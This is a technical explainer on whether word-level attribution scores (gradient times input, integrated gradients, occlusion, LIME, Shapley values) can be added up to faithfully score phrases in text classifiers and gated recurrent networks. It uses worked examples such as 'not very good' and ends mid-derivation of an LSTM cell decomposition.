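# Adding up word-level attributions to explain phrases and sentences, and whether the sums stay faithful to the model

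## Word scores, phrase scores and gated memory

Attribution methods explain a trained model's output by giving each part of the input a number. In text, the parts are usually words or tokens, the word pieces that language models work with. The number, called a word score or attribution, measures how much that word pushed a chosen output up or down. People reading these scores often want one score for a whole phrase. If a film review contains the phrase "not good", the explanation gives one score for "not" and another for "good", and the obvious way to score the phrase is to add them.

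Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) measured this pattern in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. Their model sorted film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They scored words with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output value backwards through the network. Across 213 two-word phrases, the negation scored an average of +2.5 towards the class "negative", and the positive word scored −1.4. "Not good" is a stand-in for these phrases, whose actual negations were "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor". The 213 phrases are a favourable selection, because the researchers kept only those that the model labelled negative. The model labelled 26% of the original pairs neutral and 14% positive.

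Adding the two averages gives 1.1 in favour of "negative". Whether this sum matches the phrase's effect on the model's output depends on how the method calculated the two averages and on the type of network.

### The output and its scores

A classifier of this kind ends with a vector $h_T$, its summary of the whole text. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, write the last step as

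$$z = W h_T, \qquad y_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights. The entry $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, a raw score that can take any value, and the second formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities $y_c$. A language model works the same way, with one logit for every token in its vocabulary.

Most methods here explain a logit. The probability of a class is harder to explain because it also changes when the logits of other classes change. The choice matters in practice. Arras and colleagues deleted up to three words from misclassified sentences, starting with the words that scored lowest for the true class. The methods they compared included two versions of occlusion, which blanks out one word and records the change in the output. The accuracy gain over random deletion was only half as large when occlusion tracked the logit as when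 it tracked the probability. An explanation should therefore state which output it explains.

Write $f(x)$ for the chosen output on the text $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_T)$, where $x_t$ is the vector that represents word $t$. Many methods score each coordinate of that vector and add the results to get the word score $R_t$, so the adding starts below the level of the word. The summed phrase score for a phrase $A$ carries it one step further:

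$$S_{\text{sum}}(A) = \sum_{t \in A} R_t$$

### Five ways to score a word

A toy model helps distinguish the methods. Let $n = 1$ if "not" is present and $g = 1$ if "good" is present, and let the logit for "negative" be $f(n,g) = 2ng - g$. The logit is 0 for the empty text and for "not" alone, −1 for "good" alone, and +1 for "not good".

*Gradient times input* multiplies the slope of the output at the actual input by the input: $R_t = (\nabla_{x_t} f)^\top x_t$. It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but the slope at one point can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $1 - \max(1-x,\,0)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2 but is flat at 2, so gradient times input returns a score of zero there.

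*Integrated gradients*, the remedy in the same paper, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input. For text the baseline can be the all-zero vector. Coordinate $i$ gets

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

which on the flat-topped function comes to 1, as it should. The price is somewhere between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network.

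*Occlusion* replaces one word's vector with zeros, runs the model again and records how much the output drops. It needs one extra run per word. It doesn't use gradients, so it also works on a model whose internals are inaccessible.

*LIME* deletes random sets of words from a text, records the model's output for each altered version, and fits a linear model to these outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the word scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives more weight in the fit to versions closer to the original and limits how many words the linear model can use.

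The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory. It averages the change that word $i$ makes when it joins each possible set $S$ of the other words:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all words in the text, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. A 20-word text has about a million such sets, so in practice people estimate the Shapley value from samples. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that a suitably weighted linear regression also recovers the Shapley value, so it is closely related to LIME.

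The five methods give these scores towards "negative" on the toy model. The LIME fit uses weights of 1, ½ and ¼ for texts with no, one and two words deleted.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| LIME | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The phrase moved the logit from 0 to 1. Two of the sums are three times too large.

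### Completeness and its limits

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value get the total right by construction. The property is completeness:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t = f(x) - f(x')$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and point out that LIME's default settings do not guarantee it. Gradient times input and occlusion satisfy it only in special cases, mainly linear models. Layer-wise relevance propagation is designed to satisfy a close variant, in which the scores add up to the output itself, except for the amounts absorbed by bias terms and by a small constant that keeps the method's divisions stable.

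This gives the 1.1 for "not good" a narrow meaning. The researchers fed the model two-word texts, so the phrase was the entire input and the sum had to be close to the logit. When the same two words appear in a forty-word review, completeness constrains only the total over all forty words, so a method could move any amount of score from "not good" to the rest of the review and remain complete.

Well-regarded methods do disagree in this way. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, while the Shapley value attributes one half to each variable. Both sets of scores add up to the correct total, but the scores for $x_1$ differ. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either method "somewhat subjective".

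Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, defined a property called *Sensitivity-n*. A method satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ input features, the scores in the set add up to the change in output when all $n$ are set to zero. Completeness with a zero baseline is the case where $n$ is the total number of input features. They proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and two backward-pass methods satisfy the property for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. Intuitively, a twenty-word input has twenty scores but more than a million possible sets of words to remove, so the scores cannot also record interactions, the part of a joint effect that is missing when separate effects are added.

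A more recent result suggests that a more sophisticated complete method will not differ much from this. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), for a smooth enough model, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and a sensitivity condition equals gradient times input plus a remainder. In the toy model, the remainder for integrated gradients is −1 for each word, which is as large as the effect of the whole phrase.

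The choice of $x'$ also matters, because the model may never have been trained on an all-zero word vector. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the measured drop then reflects how the model extrapolates and may have little to do with the word's role. Their own language model, Steerling-8B, was trained on texts with masked tokens, so a masked position is an ordinary input for it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use no fixed baseline. They compare the probability of the model's response under the full prompt with its average probability over every token that could fill the position, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token there.

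These refine older ideas. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) writes that researchers have recently adapted the same families of methods (perturbation, gradients, local linear models and Shapley values) to generative language models, but that scores for single tokens still miss interactions between tokens.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A score can look right but misrepresent the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work had often treated as one: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it.

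Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which plausibility and faithfulness differ. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are implausible reasons for calling a text atheist. But "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so the explanation is very probably faithful. A list of religious terms would have seemed more plausible to readers, but it would have hidden the classifier's reliance on irrelevant words.

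Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. For the phrase "not good", Arras and colleagues remark that a positive score for "not" and a negative score for "good" make intuitive sense. That match with human intuition is evidence that the scores are plausible, but not that they are faithful. Their evidence on faithfulness comes from other experiments, including arithmetic tasks in which the correct scores are known in advance.

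### Networks with gates

The toy model went wrong for the simple sums because of one term, the product $2ng$. In the networks on which researchers first studied phrase scores, products of this sort are everywhere. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector as explicit memory. In compact form, the update that Du and colleagues give for step $t$ is

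$$
\begin{aligned}
v_t &= [x_t;\, h_{t-1}]\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i v_t + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f v_t + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o v_t + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g v_t + b_g)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The vector $x_t$ represents the current word, $h_t$ is the hidden state and $c_t$ is the memory, or cell state. The vector $v_t$ is the current word's vector and the previous hidden state joined end to end. Both $h_0$ and $c_0$ are zero. Each $W$ is a matrix and each $b$ a vector of learned weights. The function $\sigma$ squeezes every coordinate into the range from 0 to 1, tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. (The vector $f_t$ has nothing to do with the output $f(x)$; the clash of letters is standard.)

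The candidate $g_t$ is the new content at step $t$. Three gates, which are vectors that multiply other signals, control the memory. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the memory, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory remains, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state. A forget-gate coordinate of 1 keeps all of the stored value, while a coordinate of 0 erases it, including anything earlier words contributed.

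The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, makes do with one state vector and two gates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(W_r v_t + b_r)\\
u_t &= \sigma(W_u v_t + b_u)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + b_g + r_t \odot (W'_g h_{t-1}))\\
h_t &= (1-u_t) \odot g_t + u_t \odot h_{t-1}
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbols have the same meanings as before, except that the candidate now has two matrices, $W_g$ for the current word and $W'_g$ for the old state. The update gate $u_t$ serves as both the forget and input gates. A coordinate of $u_t$ near 1 keeps the old state, one near 0 replaces it with the candidate, and values in between mix the two. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much the old state contributes to the candidate.

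Every gate takes $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ as inputs, so its value depends on the current word and, through the hidden state, on all the words before it. When an LSTM processes "not good", the input gate at "good" is different because "not" came first. So "not" can affect the logit both through the content it adds to the memory and by changing how much of "good" enters the memory. A single score for "not" has to cover both effects. Many classifiers, including the one in the film-review experiment, also run a second LSTM over the text from right to left, where the gates at "not" depend on "good".

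In 2019, Du and colleagues described LSTMs and GRUs as the state of the art in text classification. Transformers have since replaced them in most language work, and measurements on the older networks cannot be assumed to hold for transformers without new tests. But researchers formulated the phrase problem while working on these older networks. In an example from Du and colleagues, "I do not dislike cabin cruisers", a method may correctly give "dislike" a negative score but miss that "not dislike" has the opposite effect. Newer state space models such as Mamba also still use gated memory, computing from the input how much of their memory to keep at each step.

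## Deciding what a phrase score should measure, and when a sum measures it

To judge whether a summed phrase score is correct, we need to know what quantity it should equal. Completeness defines that quantity for a whole text, but not for a phrase within it. There are three reasonable candidates for a phrase, and they can differ even in sign for the same model and sentence.

### Three targets

The *deletion effect* is the change in the model's output from removing the phrase and keeping the rest of the text. For a phrase $S$ in a text with word set $F$, it is $f(F) - f(F \setminus S)$, where $f$ is the output on the given words alone. It suits a reader who wants to know how the phrase affected the output for this particular text, for example whether the model would still have classified a review as negative without it.

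The *stand-alone effect*, $f(S) - f(\emptyset)$, is the change in the model's output when the phrase is added to an empty input. It suits a reader who wants to know how the model treats the phrase by itself, for example whether it treats "not bad" as praise.

The third target is a *fair share of the output*. The scores of all the phrases in a text must add up to $f(F) - f(\emptyset)$, which neither of the other targets guarantees. Someone who wants to divide a decision among the paragraphs of an application needs this target. People usually score each phrase by adding up the Shapley values of its words.

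*Learning to Understand* (2024) gives an example where the choice matters. A version of BERT, a transformer language model, gave the review "Her acting never fails to impress" a sentiment score of +0.98. With "never" masked, the score fell to −0.96, so the deletion effect of "never" is +1.94. Yet the model scores "never" and "fails" as strongly negative on their own, and only their combination as positive. It is therefore correct to say both that "never" raised this review's score and that "never" alone is negative for the model.

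*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) discusses the reverse case. In a sentence containing "not interesting", occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score because deleting the word makes the sentence less negative. Jin and colleagues want a phrase to keep the same score whatever words surround it, so they average the effect of deleting it over many sampled contexts. But the negative score is right for a reader who wants to know the effect of deleting "interesting" from the original sentence.

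Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, sort existing methods by which effect each one measures. They call the stand-alone effect "pure", the deletion effect "full" and Shapley-type shares "partial". In one of their tests, a sentiment model rated "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the baseline input at 0.54. The word "but" had a negative stand-alone effect, while its deletion effect and Shapley value were both positive. They attribute the difference in sign to "but" interacting positively with "bad" and with "enjoyable".

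### Writing the model as a sum of interactions

The three targets are easier to compare after rewriting the model's output as a sum of interaction terms, one for each set of words. The term for a set $T$ is whatever $T$ adds beyond the terms of its smaller subsets:

$$m(T) = f(T) - \sum_{L \subsetneq T} m(L) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|} f(L)$$

For the empty set, $m(\emptyset) = f(\emptyset)$. For a single word, $m$ is the word's stand-alone effect. For a pair, it is the output on the pair minus the baseline output and the two stand-alone effects. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, and the Möbius transform computes them.

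Rearranging the definition gives

$$f(A) = \sum_{T \subseteq A} m(T)$$

for every set of words $A$. This is exact for any model, including a large transformer, as long as $f(A)$ is defined for every $A$. The drawback is that the number of terms doubles with every extra word.

The stand-alone effect follows at once. The output $f(S)$ contains the terms of all sets inside $S$, and subtracting $f(\emptyset)$ removes the empty one:

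$$f(S) - f(\emptyset) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} m(T)$$

For the deletion effect, $f(F)$ contains every term and $f(F \setminus S)$ contains only the terms that have no word in $S$. Their difference contains every term that touches the phrase, even by one word:

$$f(F) - f(F \setminus S) = \sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} m(T)$$

The Shapley value needs one more step. Imagine the words entering the text one at a time in random order. The term $m(T)$ appears at the moment the last word of $T$ arrives, and each word of $T$ is equally likely to be the last. So each of them receives $m(T)/|T|$ on average, and adding over the words of the phrase gives

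$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = \sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} \frac{|S \cap T|}{|T|}\, m(T)$$

All three formulas give full weight to terms wholly inside the phrase and no weight to terms wholly outside it. They differ only in how they weight terms that cross the phrase boundary, which involve at least one word inside the phrase and at least one outside. The table adds a fourth quantity, the sum of the effects of deleting each word of the phrase separately.

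| Quantity | Weight of a term inside the phrase | Weight of a term crossing the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone effect | 1 | 0 |
| Deletion effect | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 1 | the fraction of $T$ that lies in $S$ |
| Sum of single-word deletions | the number of words in $T$ | the number of words of $T$ in $S$ |

Only the sum in the last row can count an interaction more than once. Deleting any word of an interaction removes the whole interaction, so adding the deletions counts it once for each of its words in the phrase. The sum can therefore be wrong even when no interaction crosses the phrase boundary. This overcounting is why occlusion gave a total of 3 in the toy model for "not good", where the phrase moved the logit by 1.

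### A worked example: "not very good"

Suppose a model's logit for "positive" has these interaction terms on the text "not very good", and all others are zero:

- $m(\text{good}) = 2$
- $m(\text{not}) = -0.5$
- $m(\text{very}, \text{good}) = 1$
- $m(\text{not}, \text{good}) = -3.6$

"Good" is positive, "very" strengthens it, and "not" more than cancels it. The logit is −1.1 for "not very good" and −2.1 for "not good", so the model scores the first as milder criticism, much as an English speaker would.

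Now take "very good" as the phrase. One interaction crosses its boundary, the one between "not" and "good".

| Score for "very good" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone effect | 2 + 1 | 3.0 |
| Deletion effect | 2 + 1 − 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 2 + 1 − 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Sum of two single-word deletions | (1) + (2 + 1 − 3.6) | 0.4 |

The single crossing term accounts for the entire gap between 3.0 and −0.6. The sum of single-word deletions, 0.4, matches none of the targets. It has the opposite sign to the phrase's deletion effect, although both single-word deletions are exact.

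The Shapley sum falls exactly halfway between the stand-alone effect and the deletion effect when the only interactions that cross the phrase boundary are pairs, because each pair's interaction is split equally between one word in the phrase and one outside. Crossing interactions among three or more words can move the sum closer to one effect than the other. If the crossing interactions have mixed signs, the sum can fall outside the range between the two effects.

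The example also shows why someone might want the third target. If the text is split into "not" and "very good", the deletion effects are −4.1 and −0.6, which add up to −4.7, and the stand-alone effects are −0.5 and 3.0, which add up to 2.5. Only the Shapley sums, −2.3 and 1.2, add up to the actual change of −1.1. But the 1.2 for "very good" comes from a rule for sharing that change between the two parts, and neither removing the phrase nor presenting it alone would produce that number.

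### Text that repeats itself

Repetition, like negation, is a source of crossing interactions. Suppose a prompt states the same fact in two places, $A$ and $B$, and either statement is enough to raise the output by 1. Then $m(A) = m(B) = 1$ and $m(A,B) = -1$. Deleting only one statement changes nothing, so the two single-deletion effects add up to 0, but deleting both lowers the output by 1. The stand-alone effects add up to 2. The Shapley values are one half each, so they add up to the correct total of 1 for the pair.

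This matters for large language models, whose prompts often repeat instructions and retrieved facts. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score each segment of a prompt by the information it carries about the model's next token that the other segments do not. They prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, and present this as an advantage because repeating an instruction should not make it look more important.

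Sengupta and colleagues give the example of a person who asks the way to a café and gets the same directions from two passers-by. They write that a good explanation should mainly credit the first passer-by, but their own formula gives neither any credit if the two pieces of advice are identical. Such scores correctly show that either statement could be removed on its own. It is misleading, however, to add them and conclude that the repeated information had no effect. Deleting all copies together, as one unit, measures the effect of removing that information.

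### Disagreement about the fair share

The most common way to give a phrase a share of the output is to sum its words' Shapley values. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) compares this sum with two alternatives. One merges the group into a single player and calculates that player's Shapley value. The other removes the members one by one and adds up the Shapley value each has when it is removed. The order of removal doesn't affect the total.

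All three rules are weighted sums of the same interaction terms. If a term $T$ has $t$ words, $q$ of them in the phrase, its weight is

$$\underbrace{\frac{q}{t}}_{\text{sum}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{t-q+1}}_{\text{merging}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{t}}_{\text{one-by-one removal}}$$

For "very good" these give 1.2, 1.2 and 0.7. The sum and the merged value agree because the only interaction that crosses the phrase boundary involves just one word in the phrase. They would differ if there were an interaction among all three words of "not very good", since the sum would give "very good" two thirds of that interaction and merging would give it one half.

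Kępczyński and Skibski argue for one-by-one removal with a small example. Players A and B together produce one unit of value, C and D together produce another, and no other combination produces anything. Summing and merging both give the pairs {A, B} and {A, C} a value of 1. But removing A and C destroys both units, while removing A and B destroys only one. One-by-one removal reflects this difference by giving {A, C} a value of 1 and {A, B} a value of ½.

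For text, this case is a better argument against the sum than for the replacement. If A and B are the two halves of one idiom, and C and D the two halves of another, a complete idiom and two unrelated halves get the same summed score. Both direct measurements differ between them. The complete idiom has a stand-alone effect of 1 and a deletion effect of 1, while the unrelated halves have a stand-alone effect of 0 and a deletion effect of 2. One-by-one removal also discounts interactions inside the phrase. It would give "very good" a value of 2.5 even if the text contained nothing else and the phrase had moved the logit by 3.

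A separate dispute concerns texts that are divided entirely into groups. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, recommend treating each group as one player from the start. The Shapley formula then divides each interaction equally among the groups it involves. With 50 features in 5 groups, this reduces the computation by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. They see no reason to prefer the sum of individual Shapley values, because it takes longer to compute and is not in general equal to the group's Shapley value.

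Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, reach the opposite conclusion. They study how to pay the owners of training data, and show that when each owner's dataset counts as one player, an owner can often raise their total payment at other owners' expense by splitting the data among shell companies. To prevent this, they require that a group's value stay the same however anyone divides the rest of the data. They prove that the sum of individual Shapley values is the only rule that meets this requirement together with four standard ones. They call the requirement "faithfulness", but it doesn't concern whether an explanation matches a model.

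When a phrase is scored as a single unit, its Shapley value depends on how the analyst divides the rest of the text. Take an interaction among three words, one of them in the phrase. If the other two words are separate units, the phrase gets one third of the interaction. If they belong to a sentence treated as one unit, the phrase gets one half. The sum of word-level Shapley values gives the phrase one third in both cases. This stability helps when comparing explanations that divide the text differently, but it doesn't bring the sum any closer to the deletion effect or the stand-alone effect, which also don't depend on how the rest of the text is divided.

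### How large the error can be

Perhaps some cleverer choice of word scores could make the sums match the direct measurements after all. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts Models*, tested how far this can go. For word scores $\alpha_i$ and a set of words $S$, they defined two errors:

$$\text{DelErr}(\alpha, S) = \Bigl|\, f(F) - f(F \setminus S) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \,\Bigr|$$

$$\text{InsErr}(\alpha, S) = \Bigl|\, f(S) - f(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \,\Bigr|$$

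The deletion error is the gap between the summed score and the deletion effect, and the insertion error is the gap between the summed score and the stand-alone effect. You et al. added up each error over every set $S$. For a linear model, some choice of scores makes both totals zero, because the model has no interactions.

They took two simple functions that do have interactions. The *monomial* is the product of $d$ inputs that are each 0 or 1, so the output is 1 only if all $d$ words are present. Deleting one or more words from the full text lowers the output by exactly 1. Perfect scores would therefore have to add up to 1 over every set of words, from single words to the entire text, which is impossible for two or more words. For each length up to $d = 20$, they computed the smallest total deletion error that any scores can reach. This minimum closely follows the curve $e^{0.664d - 1.159}$.

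The monomial poses no such problem for insertion, because scores of zero are correct for every set except the complete text, so the smallest total insertion error is at most 1. You et al. therefore used a *binomial*, the sum of two products that share a third of the words. For the binomial, the curve fitted to the smallest total insertion error is $e^{0.198d + 1.332} + 4.778$.

Both curves grow exponentially. The 2023 paper stated this growth as theorems, with a footnote that the proof covers only 20 variables or fewer. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, instead proves a lower bound that a solver can calculate for each $d$ and states the exponential growth as a conjecture. It also applies the result to models instead of explanations, showing that any model that sums one term per feature has at least this much error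 on such functions. The difficulty comes from the products in the function. Both versions attribute it to "correlated" features, but the proofs use no statistical correlation.

An exponentially growing total sounds worse than it is, because the number of sets grows exponentially too. For the monomial, the smallest total is easy to find by hand. By symmetry, equal scores for all words are as good as any. When $d$ is even, a score of $2/d$ per word is optimal, and the total deletion error is

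$$\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$$

This confirms that the total error for the monomial also grows exponentially beyond 20 words. At $d = 20$ the total is 184,755, which agrees with the fitted curve. That is an average of about 0.18 for each of the 1,048,575 non-empty sets of words, and the average slowly falls as the text gets longer. The optimal scores add up to 2, twice the actual output. Completeness requires them to add up to 1. Under that constraint, the best choice is the Shapley value of $1/d$ per word, and the average error rises to 0.5.

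For the binomial with 18 words, scoring every word zero gives a total insertion error of 128 over 262,144 sets, or 0.0005 per set. An explanation with no content would do almost perfectly on this measure, because nearly all sets of words leave both products at zero.

So the total error over all subsets is a poor guide to the error a reader will see. A 20-word text has only 210 unbroken phrases, and a reader may care about two or three of them. For short phrases the error can be far above the average. In the 20-word monomial, a two-word phrase has a deletion effect of 1, but its Shapley values add up to 0.1, and even the scores that minimise the total error add up to 0.2.

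If a reader names a few non-overlapping phrases in advance, some set of word scores will always match their deletion effects exactly. For example, one could assign the whole effect of each phrase to its first word. Those scores would not be useful for understanding the individual words, but they show that the sum can be right for any particular phrase. The bound only rules out a single list of word scores that gives the right total for every phrase a reader might pick.

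It is also doubtful that real language models contain many twenty-word products. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, looked for interactions in a film-review classifier and in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model that answered questions about passages. A small number of interactions explained most of the output, and most of these involved fewer than five inputs. They measured faithfulness by masking inputs at random 10,000 times per text and checking how well an explanation predicted the results:

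$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\hat f - f)^2}{\sum (f - \bar f)^2}$$

Here $\hat f$ is the output the explanation predicts, $f$ is the actual output and $\bar f$ is its average. On long inputs, explanations with interactions did up to 20% better than explanations with one score per input feature. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reports a similar 20% gain across four datasets, and that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same features.

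A gap of that size suggests that single-word scores capture much of a typical model's behaviour. But $R^2$ is also an average over texts in which about half the inputs are missing at random. A summed score could have a high $R^2$ and still have the wrong sign for the one negated phrase that decided the output.

### Giving scores to groups

If no list of word scores can work for every phrase, one option is to also score groups of words, which may overlap. You et al. count a group's score towards an insertion only if the whole group is in the inserted set. In the 2025 version, they count it towards a deletion if any word of the group is deleted. The interaction terms $m(T)$ follow the same rules in the stand-alone and deletion effects. So if every non-zero interaction has its own group, with $m(T)$ as the score, both errors are zero for every phrase.

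Their theorem shows this for polynomials. If the products in a polynomial involve $m$ different groups of inputs, zero error takes at most $m$ groups. "Not very good" needs four groups: "good", "not", "very" with "good", and "not" with "good". A reader can work out the stand-alone effect or the deletion effect of any phrase in the text from these four scores. A text in which every set of words interacts would need about as many groups as there are sets, and the theorem doesn't give a way to find the right ones. The theorem's practical value depends on interactions being few, which is what Kang and colleagues found.

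You and colleagues also built a type of model around this idea, which they call Sum-of-Parts. It takes an existing classifier and adds two trained parts:

1. A group generator reads the text and selects up to 20 groups, each with 20% of the tokens.
2. The original classifier, with its weights frozen, makes a separate prediction from each group, with all other tokens masked.
3. A group selector gives each group a weight between 0 and 1, and many of these weights are zero.
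4. The final logit is the weighted sum of the groups' predictions.

The group scores add up to the output exactly because the model calculates its output by adding them, but this design reduces accuracy. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the original BERT classifier had an error rate of 31.8%, and the Sum-of-Parts version had 36.6%. That tied with the best of the other self-explaining models tested, which kept only the 20% of tokens that an older random-masking method ranked highest. The chosen tokens' overlap with human annotations was only 0.176 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for the leading alternatives, but this overlap is evidence about plausibility, not faithfulness.

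The scores explain the new model, so they do not help someone who has to account for a decision the original BERT classifier has already made. The generator and selector also both read the whole text, so deleting a group's words can change the remaining groups and their weights. A group's contribution to the sum therefore need not equal the effect of deleting it, even though the model is designed so that the contributions add up exactly.

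### When a sum is safe

The simplest safe case is a phrase that makes up the whole input, because completeness then guarantees the right total.

When no interaction crosses the boundary of a phrase inside a longer text, the sum of its words' Shapley values equals both the phrase's deletion effect and its stand-alone effect, so there is no need to choose between them. For sums of occlusion scores to do the same, interactions inside the phrase must also be absent or cancel out, a condition that few phrases worth explaining will meet.

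The way a method fills in missing words can itself create crossing interactions. Jullum and colleagues prove that their group values equal the sums if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. The first condition would be enough with a fixed baseline input, but they need the second because they replace absent features with values that are likely given the present ones. Fumagalli and colleagues show that under this kind of replacement, even a purely linear function of two correlated features acquires an interaction term. Neighbouring words are strongly dependent, so if a method fills a gap with words predicted from the context, part of a phrase's effect will be attributed to the words around it, even in a model that treats every word separately.

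Checking any phrase takes only four runs of the model: on the full text, on the text without the phrase, on the phrase alone and on the baseline input. These runs give the deletion effect and the stand-alone effect, and the difference between them is the total of all crossing interactions. For "very good" in the worked example, the difference is −3.6. A difference that large means that no single number describes the phrase, so an accurate explanation would report both effects.

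A difference near zero between the two effects is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the Shapley sum matches them. Suppose a word in the phrase has a crossing interaction of −3.6 with one outside word, and a word in the phrase also has one of +3.6 with two outside words together. The interactions cancel when the whole sentence is present, so the two effects agree. But the Shapley sum includes half of the first interaction (−1.8) and a third of the second (+1.2), so it is off by 0.6.

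Someone who already has a phrase in mind may have little reason to add up word scores, because measuring the phrase's direct effect takes two runs of the model, while exact Shapley values require a run on every subset of the words. Sums make more sense when the phrases are not known in advance, or when a reader wants to browse many of them after a single backward pass.

Often the best remedy is to extend the phrase to include the negation or the "but" that acts on it. The score for "very good" ranges from 3.0 to −0.6 depending on the measure, but when the phrase includes "not", it is the whole text, and the stand-alone effect, the deletion effect and the Shapley sum are all −1.1. In a longer review, an analyst can extend the phrase in the same way and then repeat the four-run check.

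## Summing word scores in a network that forgets

The four-run check measures a phrase by running the model with and without it. In a recurrent network, one run might be enough to see what each word contributed, because the network reads a text in order and produces a new state after every word. Researchers worked out the main versions of this idea for LSTMs and GRUs between 2017 and 2019, and later work has applied the same algebra to newer models with gated memory.

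### Scoring a word by the change at its step

The logit for class $c$ is $z_c = W_c h_T$, where $W_c$ is the row of $W$ for that class. The simplest method credits each word with the change in the hidden state at its step:

$$R_t = W_c(h_t - h_{t-1})$$

The state starts at zero, so these scores add up to the logit. For a phrase from word $q$ to word $r$, the states in between cancel and the summed score is $W_c(h_r - h_{q-1})$. Du and colleagues call this method NaiveREAT and use it as a baseline for their own.

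The network may not keep $h_r$, the state just after the phrase. If a later gate clears half of that state, half of the phrase's evidence never reaches the logit, but the phrase still gets full credit. The loss is counted in the later word's score, so a neutral word that clears away earlier praise looks like criticism. Du and colleagues warn that in texts of the form "X, but Y", the method may give X undeserved credit.

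*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) describes this fading in a GRU trained to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. A single opinion word moved the logit sharply at first, then the effect shrank over about 50 steps to a lower, steady value. A score taken at the word's own step therefore measures the peak effect rather than the smaller one that lasts.

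### The cell decomposition

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, started from the same idea but applied it to the LSTM's memory $c_t$. Their scores are factors that multiply together, so it is easier to compare their logarithms with other word scores. The logarithm of their initial score is

$$W_c\bigl[o_T \odot (\tanh(c_t) - \tanh(c_{t-1}))\bigr]$$

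This score produced many false positives, which they put down to the missing forget gates. Their correction comes from substituting the memory update $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$ into itself until only the words' own contributions remain:

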